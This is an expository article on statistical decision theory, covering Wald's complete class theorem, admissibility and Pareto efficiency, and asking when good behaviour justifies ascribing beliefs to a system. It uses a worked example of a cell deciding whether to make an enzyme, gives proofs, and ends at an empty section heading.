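# Complete Class Theorems and Pareto Efficiency as Grounds for Ascribing Beliefs

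## The problem of reading beliefs off behaviour

Complete class theorems are results in statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of how to act on uncertain evidence. Abraham Wald, who founded the field, proved the best-known one in the 1940s. It shows that, under suitable conditions, a decision rule that no alternative beats in every possible situation behaves as if it maximised expected payoff under some probability distribution. Economics has a related result about Pareto efficiency, where nothing can improve by one measure without getting worse by another. When the parts of a system share out resources efficiently, they all trade one good against another at the same rate, and an observer can read those rates as prices and sometimes as probabilities. Both results let an observer infer something that looks like a belief from good performance, which makes them attractive to anyone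 who wants to say what a bacterium, a firm or a trained neural network believes and has only its behaviour to go on.

johnswentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, put the difficulty as a question about bacteria. (The name is the forum handle of the researcher John Wentworth.) In what sense does an *E. coli* bacterium approximate a Bayesian maximiser of expected utility, when a rock does not? A Bayesian, here, is an agent that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. And what would the world model of an *E. coli* be? Some answers make the claim true of anything at all, and johnswentworth wanted one with "nontrivial and correct implications".

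Part of the complaint was that economists and others often cite the existing theorems informally to justify one particular expected-utility model of a system, with specific probabilities in it, although the theorems alone cannot justify those probabilities. The best-known framework, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, derives an agent's utilities from its choices among lotteries, but the odds in those lotteries come from outside the theorem and need not be the agent's own. johnswentworth hoped that conditions such as Pareto efficiency would determine a particular world model.

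McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) make the worry about triviality precise. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, an observer may ascribe to a system any combination of environment and goal for which its behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would give a better chance of reaching the goal at least once. Every system has such an interpretation. If the behaviour is deterministic, there is even an interpretation that makes it the only optimal behaviour, in which the system believes that any departure from it would make success impossible. For example, a rock could be interpreted as lying still because it believes that if it moved, it could never reach its goal.

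McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would often be fruitful, and they concede that their framework cannot rank it below a sensible one. The attribution is possible because the observer may invent the environment and the goal together after seeing the behaviour. Wald's theorem gives the observer less freedom, because they must specify the possible states of the world, the available actions and the payoffs before asking which probabilities fit. How much this restriction helps depends on what one means by ascribing a belief.

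### Three claims about a belief

Someone who says that a cell "believes" sugar is common might mean that it behaves as if it had a probability distribution in which sugar is common. This is a claim about the cell's inputs and outputs. McGregor and colleagues call this approach "as-if" agency. It compares what a system does with what a theory of rationality would prescribe, and leaves open whether the system is truly an agent, so a thermostat can count as an as-if agent. The online post *how we picture bayesian agents* makes the related point that the usual definition of a Bayesian agent is behavioural, and that people go wrong when they picture the agent's internals as a copy of the definition.

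Or the speaker might mean that some structure inside the cell encodes the distribution. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, similarly distinguish "black-box" models of the mind, which relate inputs to outputs, from "mechanistic" ones, which make claims about the neural machinery in between. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, offer one way to make the claim about inner structure precise. They look for a function from the system's physical states to probability distributions, such that when an input changes the state, the distribution changes as Bayesian updating requires. Beliefs found this way may be consistent but wrong about the world.

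Looking inside does not by itself solve the rock problem, however. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which builds on the same line of work, notes that a given system generally has many such interpretations. A persuasive claim about inner structure needs further evidence, for instance that altering the structure changes the behaviour as the interpretation predicts.

One can also make the normative claim that the cell ought to have such a distribution, given its evidence and what is good for it. According to Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025), Bayesian theory was originally about how people should operate, and cognitive scientists later used it to describe how minds do operate.

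The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional strategy", set out in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), is to work out what beliefs a system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and to predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He was happy to apply it to clams, thermostats and apple trees. He deliberately uses the normative claim to predict behaviour, and treats success at prediction as settling whether the belief is real.

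In applying these theorems, we have to distinguish whether an organism acts as if it had a belief, whether it ought to have that belief, and whether it represents the belief's content internally. One can be true without another. A cell in a pond where sugar is rare might act as if sugar were common, and so have an as-if belief that it ought not to have. Another cell might respond exactly as a Bayesian would because evolution set the sensitivity of one molecular switch, even though nothing in the cell represents the frequency of sugar separately from the resources needed to make the enzyme. A third might carry an accurate record of past sugar levels that doesn't affect what it makes.

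### Where the theory came from

The mathematician Abraham Wald left Vienna in 1938 and settled at Columbia University in New York. He had already worked on prices, and Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, credits him with the first sufficient conditions for the equations of a competitive economy to have a unique solution with non-negative prices. His 1939 paper on statistics treated estimation and hypothesis testing as a single problem of choosing what to do. According to Schneeweiss, it contained nearly all the main concepts of decision theory, though not always under their later names.

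Wald wanted a basis for statistics that did not need a prior, a probability distribution over states before anyone has observed anything. He thought that such a distribution often did not exist or that the experimenter did not know it. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces how Wald still used priors in his mathematics over a decade of papers. In 1939 he introduced a hypothetical prior because it "proves to be useful in deducing certain theorems". In 1947 he proved the complete class theorem, which is about rules derived from priors. In 1950 he still insisted that he used priors "merely as mathematical tools". As a practical guide he favoured, without much enthusiasm, the minimax rule, which makes the worst case as mild as possible.

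People now cite Wald's theorem to justify ascribing beliefs, but Wald declined to treat the prior as anybody's belief. Leonard Savage, a younger colleague from wartime research, wanted to base Wald's theory on personal probabilities, understood as the opinions of a reasonable person facing uncertainty.

### States, rules and payoffs

A decision problem of Wald's kind has a set of states the world might be in, a set of actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and an observation that gives some information about the state.

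The example throughout is a simple cell that can either make an enzyme to digest a certain sugar or save the resources needed to make it. The cell cannot directly detect whether the sugar is present, but it receives a signal that is right 80% of the time when the sugar is present and 80% of the time when it is absent.

| | Sugar present | Sugar absent |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for making the enzyme | +6 | −2 |
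| Payoff for not making it | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the signal indicates sugar | 80% | 20% |

A decision rule is a function from observations (here, the signals the cell might receive) to actions. The rule may be randomised, so that the cell makes the enzyme with some probability. Consider the rule "make the enzyme exactly when the signal indicates sugar". If sugar is present, the signal indicates it 80% of the time, and the expected payoff is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. If sugar is absent, the signal wrongly indicates sugar 20% of the time, and the expected payoff is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.4. The rule's payoff vector, which lists its expected payoff in each state, is (4.8, −0.4). We can calculate this vector without assuming anything about how likely sugar is.

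Statisticians usually work with losses instead of payoffs. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used the loss from a decision when a given state is true. The "risk" of a rule in that state is its expected loss. Loss and risk are here the negatives of payoff and expected payoff.

One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. These comparisons need no probabilities over states, which is why they suited Wald.

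A prior lets us give each rule a single score. If sugar is present with probability *p*, the rule above has an overall expected payoff of 4.8*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*). A rule is Bayes-optimal under that prior if it maximises this score among all available rules. The central notion is an implied prior, which is any prior under which an observed rule is Bayes-optimal. A full-support prior gives every state a probability above zero.

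Bayes' rule says how a prior should change once the signal arrives. After a signal that indicates sugar, the new probability of sugar is

0.8*p* / [0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)].

If sugar is present one time in ten, a positive signal raises its probability only to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. The numerator is the probability that sugar is present and the signal is positive. The denominator adds the 0.18 probability of a false alarm. The result is this low because sugar is usually absent, so false alarms outnumber correct positive signals.

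The set-up is highly simplified, but biologists do study similar problems. *Environmental Statistics and Optimal Regulation* (2014) models a cell whose success depends on the true concentration of a nutrient, but which must set its enzyme level from a noisy reading of it. Combining the reading with prior knowledge helps when the noise is moderate, because a very good sensor makes the prior unnecessary and a very poor one makes the reading worthless. Real *E. coli* can behave more strangely than this model cell. *Taking chances and making mistakes* reports that whether a single cell starts to grow on lactose can depend on a chance event in its recent past. The cell cannot sense lactose outside it, and lactose cannot diffuse through its membrane, so the cell can respond only after a random burst of gene activity has produced enough of the protein that carries lactose inside.

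The framework also gives a first answer about the rock. A rock has only one action, and therefore only one decision rule. That rule is admissible because it has no alternatives, and it is Bayes-optimal under every prior, so calling the rock a Bayesian excludes nothing. The cell, by contrast, has alternative rules that respond differently to the same signal, and some of them do worse.

### The picture in two dimensions

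With two states, every rule can be plotted as a point on a graph. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, uses the example of choosing how to get to work on a day that may be sunny or rainy. With the notes' losses turned into payoffs and the sunny-day payoff listed first, cycling gives (0, −8), public transit (−2, −5), driving (−5, −3) and staying at home (−25, −25). The horizontal axis shows the sunny-day payoff and the vertical axis the rainy-day payoff, so better means further right and further up.

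Staying at home is in the lower left of the plot, and all three alternatives dominate it. None of those three dominates another. For example, switching from the bicycle to transit raises the payoff by 3 in the rain but lowers it by 2 in the sun. The three alternatives are therefore Pareto-efficient when the payoff in each state is treated as a separate measure. Admissibility is Pareto efficiency across states.

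The commuter can also toss a coin, possibly a biased one, to choose between transit and the car. The resulting payoffs lie on the straight segment between the two points, at a position determined by the coin's bias. Mixing all four options fills in a four-sided figure with the original options at its corners. The figure is convex, which means that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If *x* and *y* belong to it, so does *tx* + (1 − *t*)*y* for every *t* from 0 to 1. A disc, unlike a crescent, is convex. The efficient mixtures form the upper-right edge, which runs from the bicycle through transit to the car.

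Convexity matters because of the separating hyperplane theorem. If two convex sets in the plane share no points, some straight line separates them, though either set may touch the line. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. Separation can fail if a set is not convex. For example, no straight line can separate a crescent from a disc sitting in its hollow.

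The points that are better than transit in both states fill the quadrant above and to the right of the transit point. Since transit is efficient, this quadrant does not overlap the commuter's figure. Both are convex, so a line separates them, and it must pass through the transit point, where they meet. One such line is the one on which the two payoffs add up to −7. Cycling and driving each total −8, so they fall below it.

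If the probability of sun is *s*, all the points on this sheet with the same expected payoff lie on a line of slope −*s*/(1 − *s*). The Bayes-optimal choice is the last point of the figure that the line touches as it slides up and to the right. At a 90% chance of sun, the line is steep and the last point is the bicycle. At 50% it is transit, and at 10% the car. At exactly 60%, the line lies along the edge from bicycle to transit, so those two and every mixture of them tie; at 40% the same happens between transit and the car. An observer who trusts the payoff table and sees the commuter take transit can therefore infer an implied probability of sun between 40% and 60%. Wald's theorem guarantees that every undominated choice has at least one prior that would justify it.

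## Undominated decision rules and Wald's theorem

### Complete classes

A set of decision rules is a complete class if every rule outside the set is dominated by some rule in it. Anyone looking for a good rule can then confine the search to the class. The set of all rules is trivially complete, because it leaves nothing out, so the useful complete classes are the small ones. Wald credited the idea to the statistician Erich Lehmann.

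Every complete class contains all the admissible rules, because any rule outside the class is dominated by a rule in it, and no admissible rule is dominated. A complete class is minimal if no proper subset of it is complete. If a minimal complete class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules.

An essentially complete class meets a weaker condition, which is that for each rule left out, some rule in the class does at least as well in every state. Suppose the cell could make either of two enzymes that work equally well. The rules that use only the first enzyme form an essentially complete class, but not a complete one, because following the signal with the second enzyme is admissible and so no rule in the class dominates it.

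A minimal complete class need not exist. *Solutions to the Exercises of Section 2.1*, a set of decision theory answers, gives an example with a single state. When its losses are converted to payoffs, the available payoffs are all the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Every rule is worse than some other, so no rule is admissible. The rules with rational payoffs form a complete class, and so do the rules with irrational payoffs, though the two classes share no rules.

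Wald's theorems of 1947 concerned problems with a continuous range of states. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) restates one of them. The states form a closed and bounded region, such as all sugar concentrations from zero to some maximum. The payoffs and the probabilities of the observations vary continuously with the state, the set of actions satisfies a similar condition, and each prior has only one Bayes-optimal rule. Under these assumptions, every Bayes-optimal rule is admissible, and these rules form an essentially complete class. Wald also proved a version for sequential problems, in which the experimenter decides after each observation whether to stop or pay for another.

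With finitely many states, the argument needs little more than the separating hyperplane theorem. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later devoted a paper to the finite case, *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951).

### The finite theorem and its proof

Suppose that there are finitely many states, observations and actions, that all payoffs are finite, and that randomised rules are available. Then:

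1. A rule that is Bayes-optimal under a full-support prior is admissible.
2. An admissible rule is Bayes-optimal under at least one prior.

The proof of (1) is a short calculation. Let π₁, …, πₖ be the prior probabilities of the *k* states, all above zero, and let *v* = (v₁, …, vₖ) be the payoff vector of a rule that is optimal under this prior. If a rule with payoff vector *w* dominated it, the second rule's overall expected payoff would be higher by

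π₁(w₁ − v₁) + … + πₖ(wₖ − vₖ).

No term here is negative, because *w* is at least as good as *v* in every state. At least one term is positive, because *w* is better in some state and that state has a positive probability. So *w* would have the higher expected payoff, which contradicts the assumption that *v* was optimal.

For (2), let *v* be the payoff vector of an admissible rule, and let *V* be the set of all attainable payoff vectors. Mixing makes *V* convex, as it did for the commuter. Let *Q* be the set of all vectors, attainable or not, that are better than *v* in every state. *Q* is also convex, and with two states it is the quadrant from the earlier picture. *V* and *Q* have no point in common, because an attainable point in *Q* would dominate *v*.

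The separating hyperplane theorem now supplies a constant *c* and weights n₁, …, nₖ, not all zero, such that

n₁x₁ + … + nₖxₖ ≤ *c* for every *x* in *V*, and

n₁y₁ + … + nₖyₖ ≥ *c* for every *y* in *Q*.

The list of weights is a vector normal (perpendicular) to the hyperplane. Since *v* belongs to *V*, its weighted sum is at most *c*. But *Q* contains points arbitrarily close to *v*, so the sum is also at least *c*. It therefore equals *c*, and no attainable vector has a higher weighted sum.

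To turn the weights into probabilities, we first need to show that none of them is negative. If n₁ were negative, we could take any point in *Q* and keep raising its first coordinate. The point would stay in *Q*, since it only gets better, but its weighted sum would eventually drop below *c*, contradicting the second inequality. The same argument applies to every other weight, so they are all zero or positive. They are not all zero, so their total is positive, and dividing each one by the total gives numbers that add up to 1. These numbers form a probability distribution over the states. The division doesn't change which vector has the highest weighted sum, so *v* is Bayes-optimal under this distribution.

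In the cell's problem, for example, one line through the payoff vector (4.8, −0.4) has the normal vector (1, 3). With 1 and 3 as weights, the weighted sum of the payoffs is 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6, and no other attainable vector reaches 3.6. Dividing the weights by their sum, 4, gives a prior of 25% for sugar and 75% for no sugar.

*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses the same construction and distinguishes the normal vector π, a geometric object, from the prior Π obtained by rescaling it. The proof does not use anyone's opinion about the state of the world to find this direction in the space of payoffs or to rescale it. Whether to interpret the result as a belief is a further question.

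Completeness is a slightly stronger claim than (2): every rule outside the class is dominated by a rule inside it. Chaganty (1986) points out in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* that (2) holds for any finite set of states without further conditions on the attainable set, whereas completeness needs some. The finite problem meets them, because its attainable set is bounded and includes its boundary. For any dominated rule, there is therefore a vector with the largest coordinate total among the attainable vectors that are at least as good as the rule's vector in every state. Nothing can dominate this vector, since a dominating vector would have a larger total still. So every dominated rule is dominated by an admissible one. The admissible rules therefore form a minimal complete class, and by (2) each of them has an implied prior.

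### The cell's implied prior

The cell has two possible signals and two possible actions, so there are four rules without randomisation. With *p* as the prior probability of sugar, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Payoff if sugar is present | Payoff if sugar is absent | Overall expected payoff | Bayes-optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make the enzyme | 6 | −2 | 8*p* − 2 | *p* ≥ 4/7 |
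| Follow the signal | 4.8 | −0.4 | 5.2*p* − 0.4 | 1/13 ≤ *p* ≤ 4/7 |
| Never make the enzyme | 0 | 0 | 0 | *p* ≤ 1/13 |
| Reverse the signal | 1.2 | −1.6 | 2.8*p* − 1.6 | never |

Following the signal beats never making the enzyme when 5.2*p* − 0.4 is above zero, so when *p* is above 1/13, or about 8%. It beats always making the enzyme when 5.2*p* − 0.4 is above 8*p* − 2, so when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. An observer who sees the cell follow its signal, and who trusts the payoffs and the 80% accuracy, can infer that its implied prior for sugar is between these limits. This range is wide, and includes both priors on which sugar is rare and priors on which it is more likely than not.

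One can check the limits by working out what the cell should do after each signal. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves that one can always find the best rule under a prior this way, by updating on each possible observation and choosing the best action for that case alone. One need not search through all the functions from observations to actions.

If the probability of sugar after the signal is *q*, making the enzyme yields 6*q* − 2(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive when *q* exceeds 1/4. A signal that indicates sugar multiplies the odds of sugar by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a prior of 1/13, or odds of 1 to 12, becomes odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 1/4. A signal that indicates no sugar divides the odds by 4, so a prior of 4/7, or odds of 4 to 3, also becomes a probability of 1/4. For priors between 1/13 and 4/7, the probability of sugar is above 1/4 after a signal that indicates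 sugar and below 1/4 after one that indicates no sugar. At the earlier prior of one in ten, the two probabilities are about 31% and 3%.

Reversing the signal has no implied prior. It does worse in both states than following the signal, so no opinion about how common sugar is could justify it.

Randomised rules can also be dominated. A cell that ignored its signal and made the enzyme half the time would have the payoff vector (3, −1), which following the signal dominates. But some randomised rules are admissible, and they narrow down the implied prior more than deterministic ones do. Suppose the cell never makes the enzyme after a negative signal and makes it half the time after a positive one. Its payoff vector is (2.4, −0.2), midway between those for never making the enzyme and following the signal. This rule is optimal only if the cell is indifferent after a positive signal, so the implied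 prior is exactly 1/13.

Rougier warns that a rule's inadmissibility is no reason to replace it with just any admissible rule. Always making the enzyme and never making it are both admissible, for example, but neither dominates reversing the signal. If sugar were absent, a cell that reverses its signal would do worse by switching to always making the enzyme (−2 instead of −1.6). If sugar were present, it would do worse by switching to never making it (0 instead of 1.2). In a large problem, one may know that a better rule exists without being able to find it, and Rougier notes that statisticians sometimes keep using inadmissible rules.

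Rules that look sensible can be dominated too. Polson and Zantedeschi describe a forecaster who predicts the next toss of a possibly biased coin by quoting the frequency of heads so far. The payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. After three heads in three tosses, the forecast is a 100% chance of heads, so a tail would bring a payoff of minus infinity. Such a run can happen whatever the coin's bias, so the expected payoff is minus infinity in every state. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts before dividing changes the forecast to 87.5% and keeps the expected payoff finite for every bias.

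### What randomisation does

The proof of (2) needed the attainable set to be convex, which randomised rules ensure. Demski (2018) shows in *Complete Class* that without them, an undominated action may not be optimal under any prior. Suppose there are two states, no observations, and three actions with payoff vectors (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). None of the three dominates another, but no prior makes (2, 2) optimal. If the first state has probability *p*, the second action has an expected payoff of 10 − 9*p* and the third has 1 + 9*p*. At least one of these is always 5.5 or more, while the first action always yields 2.

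So if the agent had to choose one of these actions outright, (2, 2) would be undominated but have no implied prior, which would make (2) false. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two actions gives (5.5, 5.5), which dominates (2, 2). So does any mixture of the two that takes the third action with probability from 1/9 to 8/9.

No mixture of the bicycle and the car dominates public transit, the commuter's middle option, because transit's payoffs of (−2, −5) lie above the line from the bicycle to the car. If transit had given (−3, −6), it would still have beaten the bicycle in the rain and the car in the sun, but a fair coin flip between the bicycle's (0, −8) and the car's (−5, −3) would have dominated it, with expected payoffs of (−2.5, −5.5).

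A system that cannot randomise might choose an action like (2, 2), which is the best available by some standards, such as Wald's minimax rule, even though no prior makes it optimal. An observer who wants to use the theorem to ascribe a prior therefore has to know that mixtures were available and that expected payoffs are the right way to evaluate them.

An agent does not always need to randomise. According to Schneeweiss, Wald showed that randomised rules are unnecessary when there are finitely many states and decisions and the observation varies continuously. Roughly, the agent can then use the fine detail of the observation instead of a coin, for example by deciding on the last digit of a precise reading. Duanmu and Roy give another case, in which actions are quantities and payoffs show diminishing returns to the quantity in every state. Choosing the average quantity every time then does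 at least as well as randomising. For example, a cell that can make any amount of enzyme might make a moderate amount, where a cell that can make only all or none would have to randomise.

### Priors that give a state no chance

The two halves of the theorem place different conditions on the prior. Any rule that is optimal under a full-support prior is admissible, but the proof of the converse shows only that an admissible rule is optimal under some prior, which might assign zero probability to some states.

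A prior that gives a state zero probability can make a dominated rule Bayes-optimal, because payoffs in that state don't affect the expected payoff. Suppose the cell had a wasteful variant of "always make the enzyme", with payoffs of 6 if sugar is present and −3 if it is absent. The original rule, with payoffs of 6 and −2, dominates the variant, but both are Bayes-optimal if the prior makes sugar certain. *The main theorems of decision theory*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a rectangular attainable set. If the prior gives the second state zero probability, every point along one side of the rectangle is optimal, but only one corner of that side is admissible.

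If a rule is the only Bayes-optimal rule for some prior, it is admissible, even if the prior rules out some states by giving them probability zero. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) recall this standard result in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*. It holds because any rule that dominated the optimal rule would also be optimal under the same prior, contradicting uniqueness.

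In the finite problem, every admissible rule is optimal under some full-support prior. Finitely many observations and actions allow only finitely many rules without randomisation, and mixing these rules produces a polytope, a figure with flat sides and finitely many corners. The cell's polytope is a parallelogram with the cell's four rules at the corners.

The proof starts from the directions in which one can move from an admissible point *v* and stay inside the polytope for at least a short distance. None of these directions is an improvement, meaning one that lowers no coordinate and raises at least one, because even a short step along it would reach a point that dominates *v*. In a polytope, the available directions form a closed convex cone. The improvements whose coordinates total 1 form a closed and bounded convex set. Since these two sets don't meet, there is a gap between them. One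 can therefore choose weights for the coordinates, defining a hyperplane through *v*, such that the weighted sum doesn't increase in any available direction but strictly increases in every direction of improvement. Raising a single coordinate is an improvement, so each weight must be strictly positive. Rescaling the weights to total 1 gives a full-support prior.

For example, the cell that never makes the enzyme acts optimally for a prior of zero but also for a prior of 5%, so an observer need not interpret it as certain that there is no sugar.

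When the attainable set is curved, the only prior implied by an undominated option may give some state probability 0. Suppose the attainable payoff vectors fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The point (1, 0) is undominated because no other point in the disc has a first coordinate as high as 1. The disc's tangent at that point is vertical, so the only implied prior gives the first state probability 1 and the second state probability 0.

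No other prior works, because if the second state has any positive probability, a small enough step up the edge of the disc from (1, 0) is worth taking. A step of 0.01 gains about 0.01 in the second state and loses about 0.00005 in the first, so the gain is about 200 times the loss. This ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks.

A change to the cell's sensor has the same effect as the disc, which may seem contrived. Suppose that the signal is a continuous chemical reading that is normally distributed, with the same spread in both states and a higher mean when sugar is present. A high enough reading then favours sugar by any ratio, however large. A cell that gave sugar any positive probability should therefore make the enzyme after some readings, so never making it is optimal only if the prior probability of sugar is exactly zero. Never making it is still admissible, because a cell that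 sometimes makes the enzyme sometimes wastes resources when there is no sugar. An observer would have to treat a cell that never makes the enzyme as certain that sugar is absent, whereas with the two-valued signal the observer could ascribe to it any prior for sugar up to 1/13.

In Rougier's statement of the theorem, which assumes finitely many states, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal under a positive prior. The disc is a counterexample with finitely many states, so the observations and actions must be finite too, or some other condition must give the attainable set flat sides.

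Economists face the same problem when they ask whether each efficient outcome for a group maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) solve it by maximising in rounds. The first round may give some members zero weight, each later round chooses only among the options that tied in the round before, and the last round gives every member positive weight. If states take the place of members, the cell that is certain of sugar would first narrow its choice to the two rules that yield 6 when sugar is present. It would then compare those two rules in the other state and reject the wasteful variant.

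Che and colleagues also discuss a 1953 theorem by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell. By this theorem, every undominated point in a closed convex set is a limit of points that are optimal for strictly positive weights. The point (1, 0) on the disc is the limit of such points as the weight on the second state shrinks towards zero. The converse fails in three or more dimensions, where a limit of such points can be dominated.

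Duanmu and colleagues instead allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, among the ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability. On the disc, (1, 0) is optimal for someone who gives the second state an infinitesimal probability, because every other ordinary point does worse by an ordinary amount in the first state. The result holds for any number of states, but such a prior is harder to interpret as a belief that a physical system might have.

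### Observation errors as part of the state

The theorem derives a prior from behaviour, but the set-up already included likelihoods, which are the probabilities of observations given states. The cell's signal was right 80% of the time, and the payoff vectors depended on that number. Demski objects that an argument for using probabilities shouldn't begin by assuming them.

Demski fixes this by describing the states in more detail. For example, a thermometer might show one degree when the true temperature is zero. The more detailed description has two states in which the temperature is zero, one where the thermometer shows zero and one where it shows one, rather than a single state that produces the error with some probability. Each state now determines the observation, so every likelihood is 0 or 1. The proof then works as before, and the probability of an error becomes part of the prior.

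Mixed rules also presuppose probabilities, which Demski finds harder to remove because the proof depends on mixing. Demski only sketches a solution, which is to treat a mixed rule as an ordinary rule that responds to coin tosses, and to divide each state further by how the coins land. This step relies on a separate mathematical result about representing preferences by utilities.

For the cell, Demski's treatment of likelihoods produces four states.

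| Rule | Sugar, positive signal | Sugar, negative signal | No sugar, positive signal | No sugar, negative signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make the enzyme | 6 | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Follow the signal | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Never make the enzyme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the signal | 0 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

Reversing the signal is no longer dominated. It does better than following the signal when sugar is present and the signal misses it. It even has full-support implied priors, which are those that put the probability of sugar above 1/4 after a negative signal and below 1/4 after a positive one. A cell that reverses its signal now counts as rational and as believing that its sensor is misleading.

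Every rule in this version of the problem is admissible, including all the randomised ones. Making the enzyme more often after a given signal helps if sugar is present and hurts if it is absent, so no change in behaviour improves the outcome in every state. The theorem could still exclude a cell that made the enzyme and immediately destroyed it, if that were an option, but it cannot rule out any way of responding to the signal.

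Demski's version suits someone who wants to justify probabilities from scratch. An observer who wants to learn about a particular cell does better to measure how often its sensor is right and include that accuracy in the decision problem. If the accuracy is fixed at 80%, reversing the signal is a mistake no matter how common sugar is.

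## Problems with infinitely many states

A cell that responds to the concentration of a sugar, and not just to its presence, faces infinitely many states. Its payoff vectors have infinitely many entries, so the proof for finitely many states no longer applies as it stands. Some admissible rules have no implied prior.

### Missing limits

Sometimes a prior has no Bayes-optimal rule. Hult gives an example in which the state is a number and the agent loses only if it guesses a lower number. A higher guess is always more likely to succeed, so no guess is best.

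Infinitely many actions can cause similar problems even with two states. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) describes a forecaster who states a probability for an event and another for its opposite. The forecaster loses the squared error of each forecast, plus 0.5 for each forecast on the wrong side of one half. A forecast just above one half for the event gives payoffs close to −0.5 if the event happens and −1.5 if it does not. A forecast of exactly one half gives −1 either way, so no forecast attains the limit (−0.5, −1.5). The set of attainable payoffs is therefore not closed, meaning it lacks part of its edge. Near the gap, some dominated rules are dominated only by other dominated rules, so the admissible rules do not form a complete class.

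An admissible rule may also lack an implied prior. Suppose sugar is present in an unknown fraction *t* of moments, where *t* is above 0 and at most 1. The cell observes one moment and sets its readiness between 0 and 1, and its payoff is minus the squared difference between its readiness and *t*. Always staying at 0 is admissible, because any rule that ever goes above 0 does worse when *t* is small enough. But no prior makes it optimal, because the best readiness under a prior is the average value of *t* given the observation, which is positive since *t* is always positive.

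This example restates one from Duanmu and Roy. They label the states with the points of the closed interval from 0 to 1, but expected payoffs then jump at one end. So a closed and bounded set of states is not enough without continuous expected payoffs.

### The Wald–Le Cam theorem

The theorems that still hold for infinitely many states assume conditions, usually compactness, that supply the missing limits. Roughly, a set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that approaches some member of the set. The set of concentrations from 0 to some maximum is compact. Removing 0 makes it non-compact, because a sequence of concentrations can approach 0, which is no longer in the set.

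Wald's 1947 theorem for a compact set of states needs only ordinary priors. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) includes a version that assumes that expected payoffs are continuous and that the attainable set contains its efficient edge, though the whole set need not be closed. Polson and Zantedeschi explain that when attainable payoff vectors approach a limit, it is enough for some available rule to do at least as well as the limit in every state.

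For other sets of states, Wald assumed instead that the set of rules is compact under some notion of closeness. He also assumed that a limit of rules does at least as well in every state as the limit of their payoffs. Under these assumptions, the rules that come within any chosen margin of the best under some prior, which may depend on the margin, form an essentially complete class. Polson and Zantedeschi note that a compact set of actions does not guarantee a compact set of rules.

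Wald also showed that admissible rules are limits of Bayes-optimal ones, and the statistician Lucien Le Cam extended the result in 1955. Duanmu and Roy give a modern version for problems in which the action is a number or a list of numbers, from a closed convex set. It assumes that:

- every observation has a positive probability density in every state;
- the average of two different actions always has a higher payoff than a coin toss between them has in expectation;
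- when actions approach a limit, the payoff there is at least the limit of their payoffs;
- the payoff falls without bound as the action grows.

Under these assumptions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. That is, there is a sequence of priors, each on finitely many states, whose Bayes-optimal actions approach the rule's action for almost every observation.

The proof applies the finite theorem to larger and larger finite sets of states. On each set, some Bayes-optimal rule does at least as well as the given rule. Under the conditions on payoffs, we can extract a limit from these Bayes-optimal rules, and this limit does at least as well as the given rule in every state. Since the given rule is admissible, the two must tie in every state. They must then be the same rule, because otherwise their average would dominate both.

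### Improper priors

Suppose the cell estimates the level of one chemical on a scale where any number is possible. Its reading *x* has normally distributed noise with variance 1, and its payoff is minus the squared error. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *k*, the Bayes-optimal estimate is *k*²*x*/(*k*² + 1). This is half the reading when *k* is 1, 90% of it when *k* is 3, and 99% when *k* is 10. As *k* grows, the estimate approaches the reading itself. Reporting the reading is admissible, but no prior makes it Bayes-optimal.

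An improper prior is a weighting of the states whose total weight is infinite, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. One example is the flat prior, which gives equal weight to all intervals of equal length. Bayes' rule can still yield a probability distribution after an observation. Multiplying the flat prior by the probability density of the reading in each state gives weights with a finite total, and rescaling them produces a normal distribution centred on *x*, whose mean is the cell's estimate.

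A generalised Bayes rule chooses the best action under a distribution obtained in this way. The statistician Jerome Sacks introduced the term in 1963, after asking whether limits of Bayes-optimal rules always come from some such weighting. According to Duanmu and Roy, later work showed that, under conditions on payoffs much like those above, every admissible estimator is generalised Bayes in a broad class of models, including the normal model. However, some generalised Bayes estimators are inadmissible.

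### Stein's example

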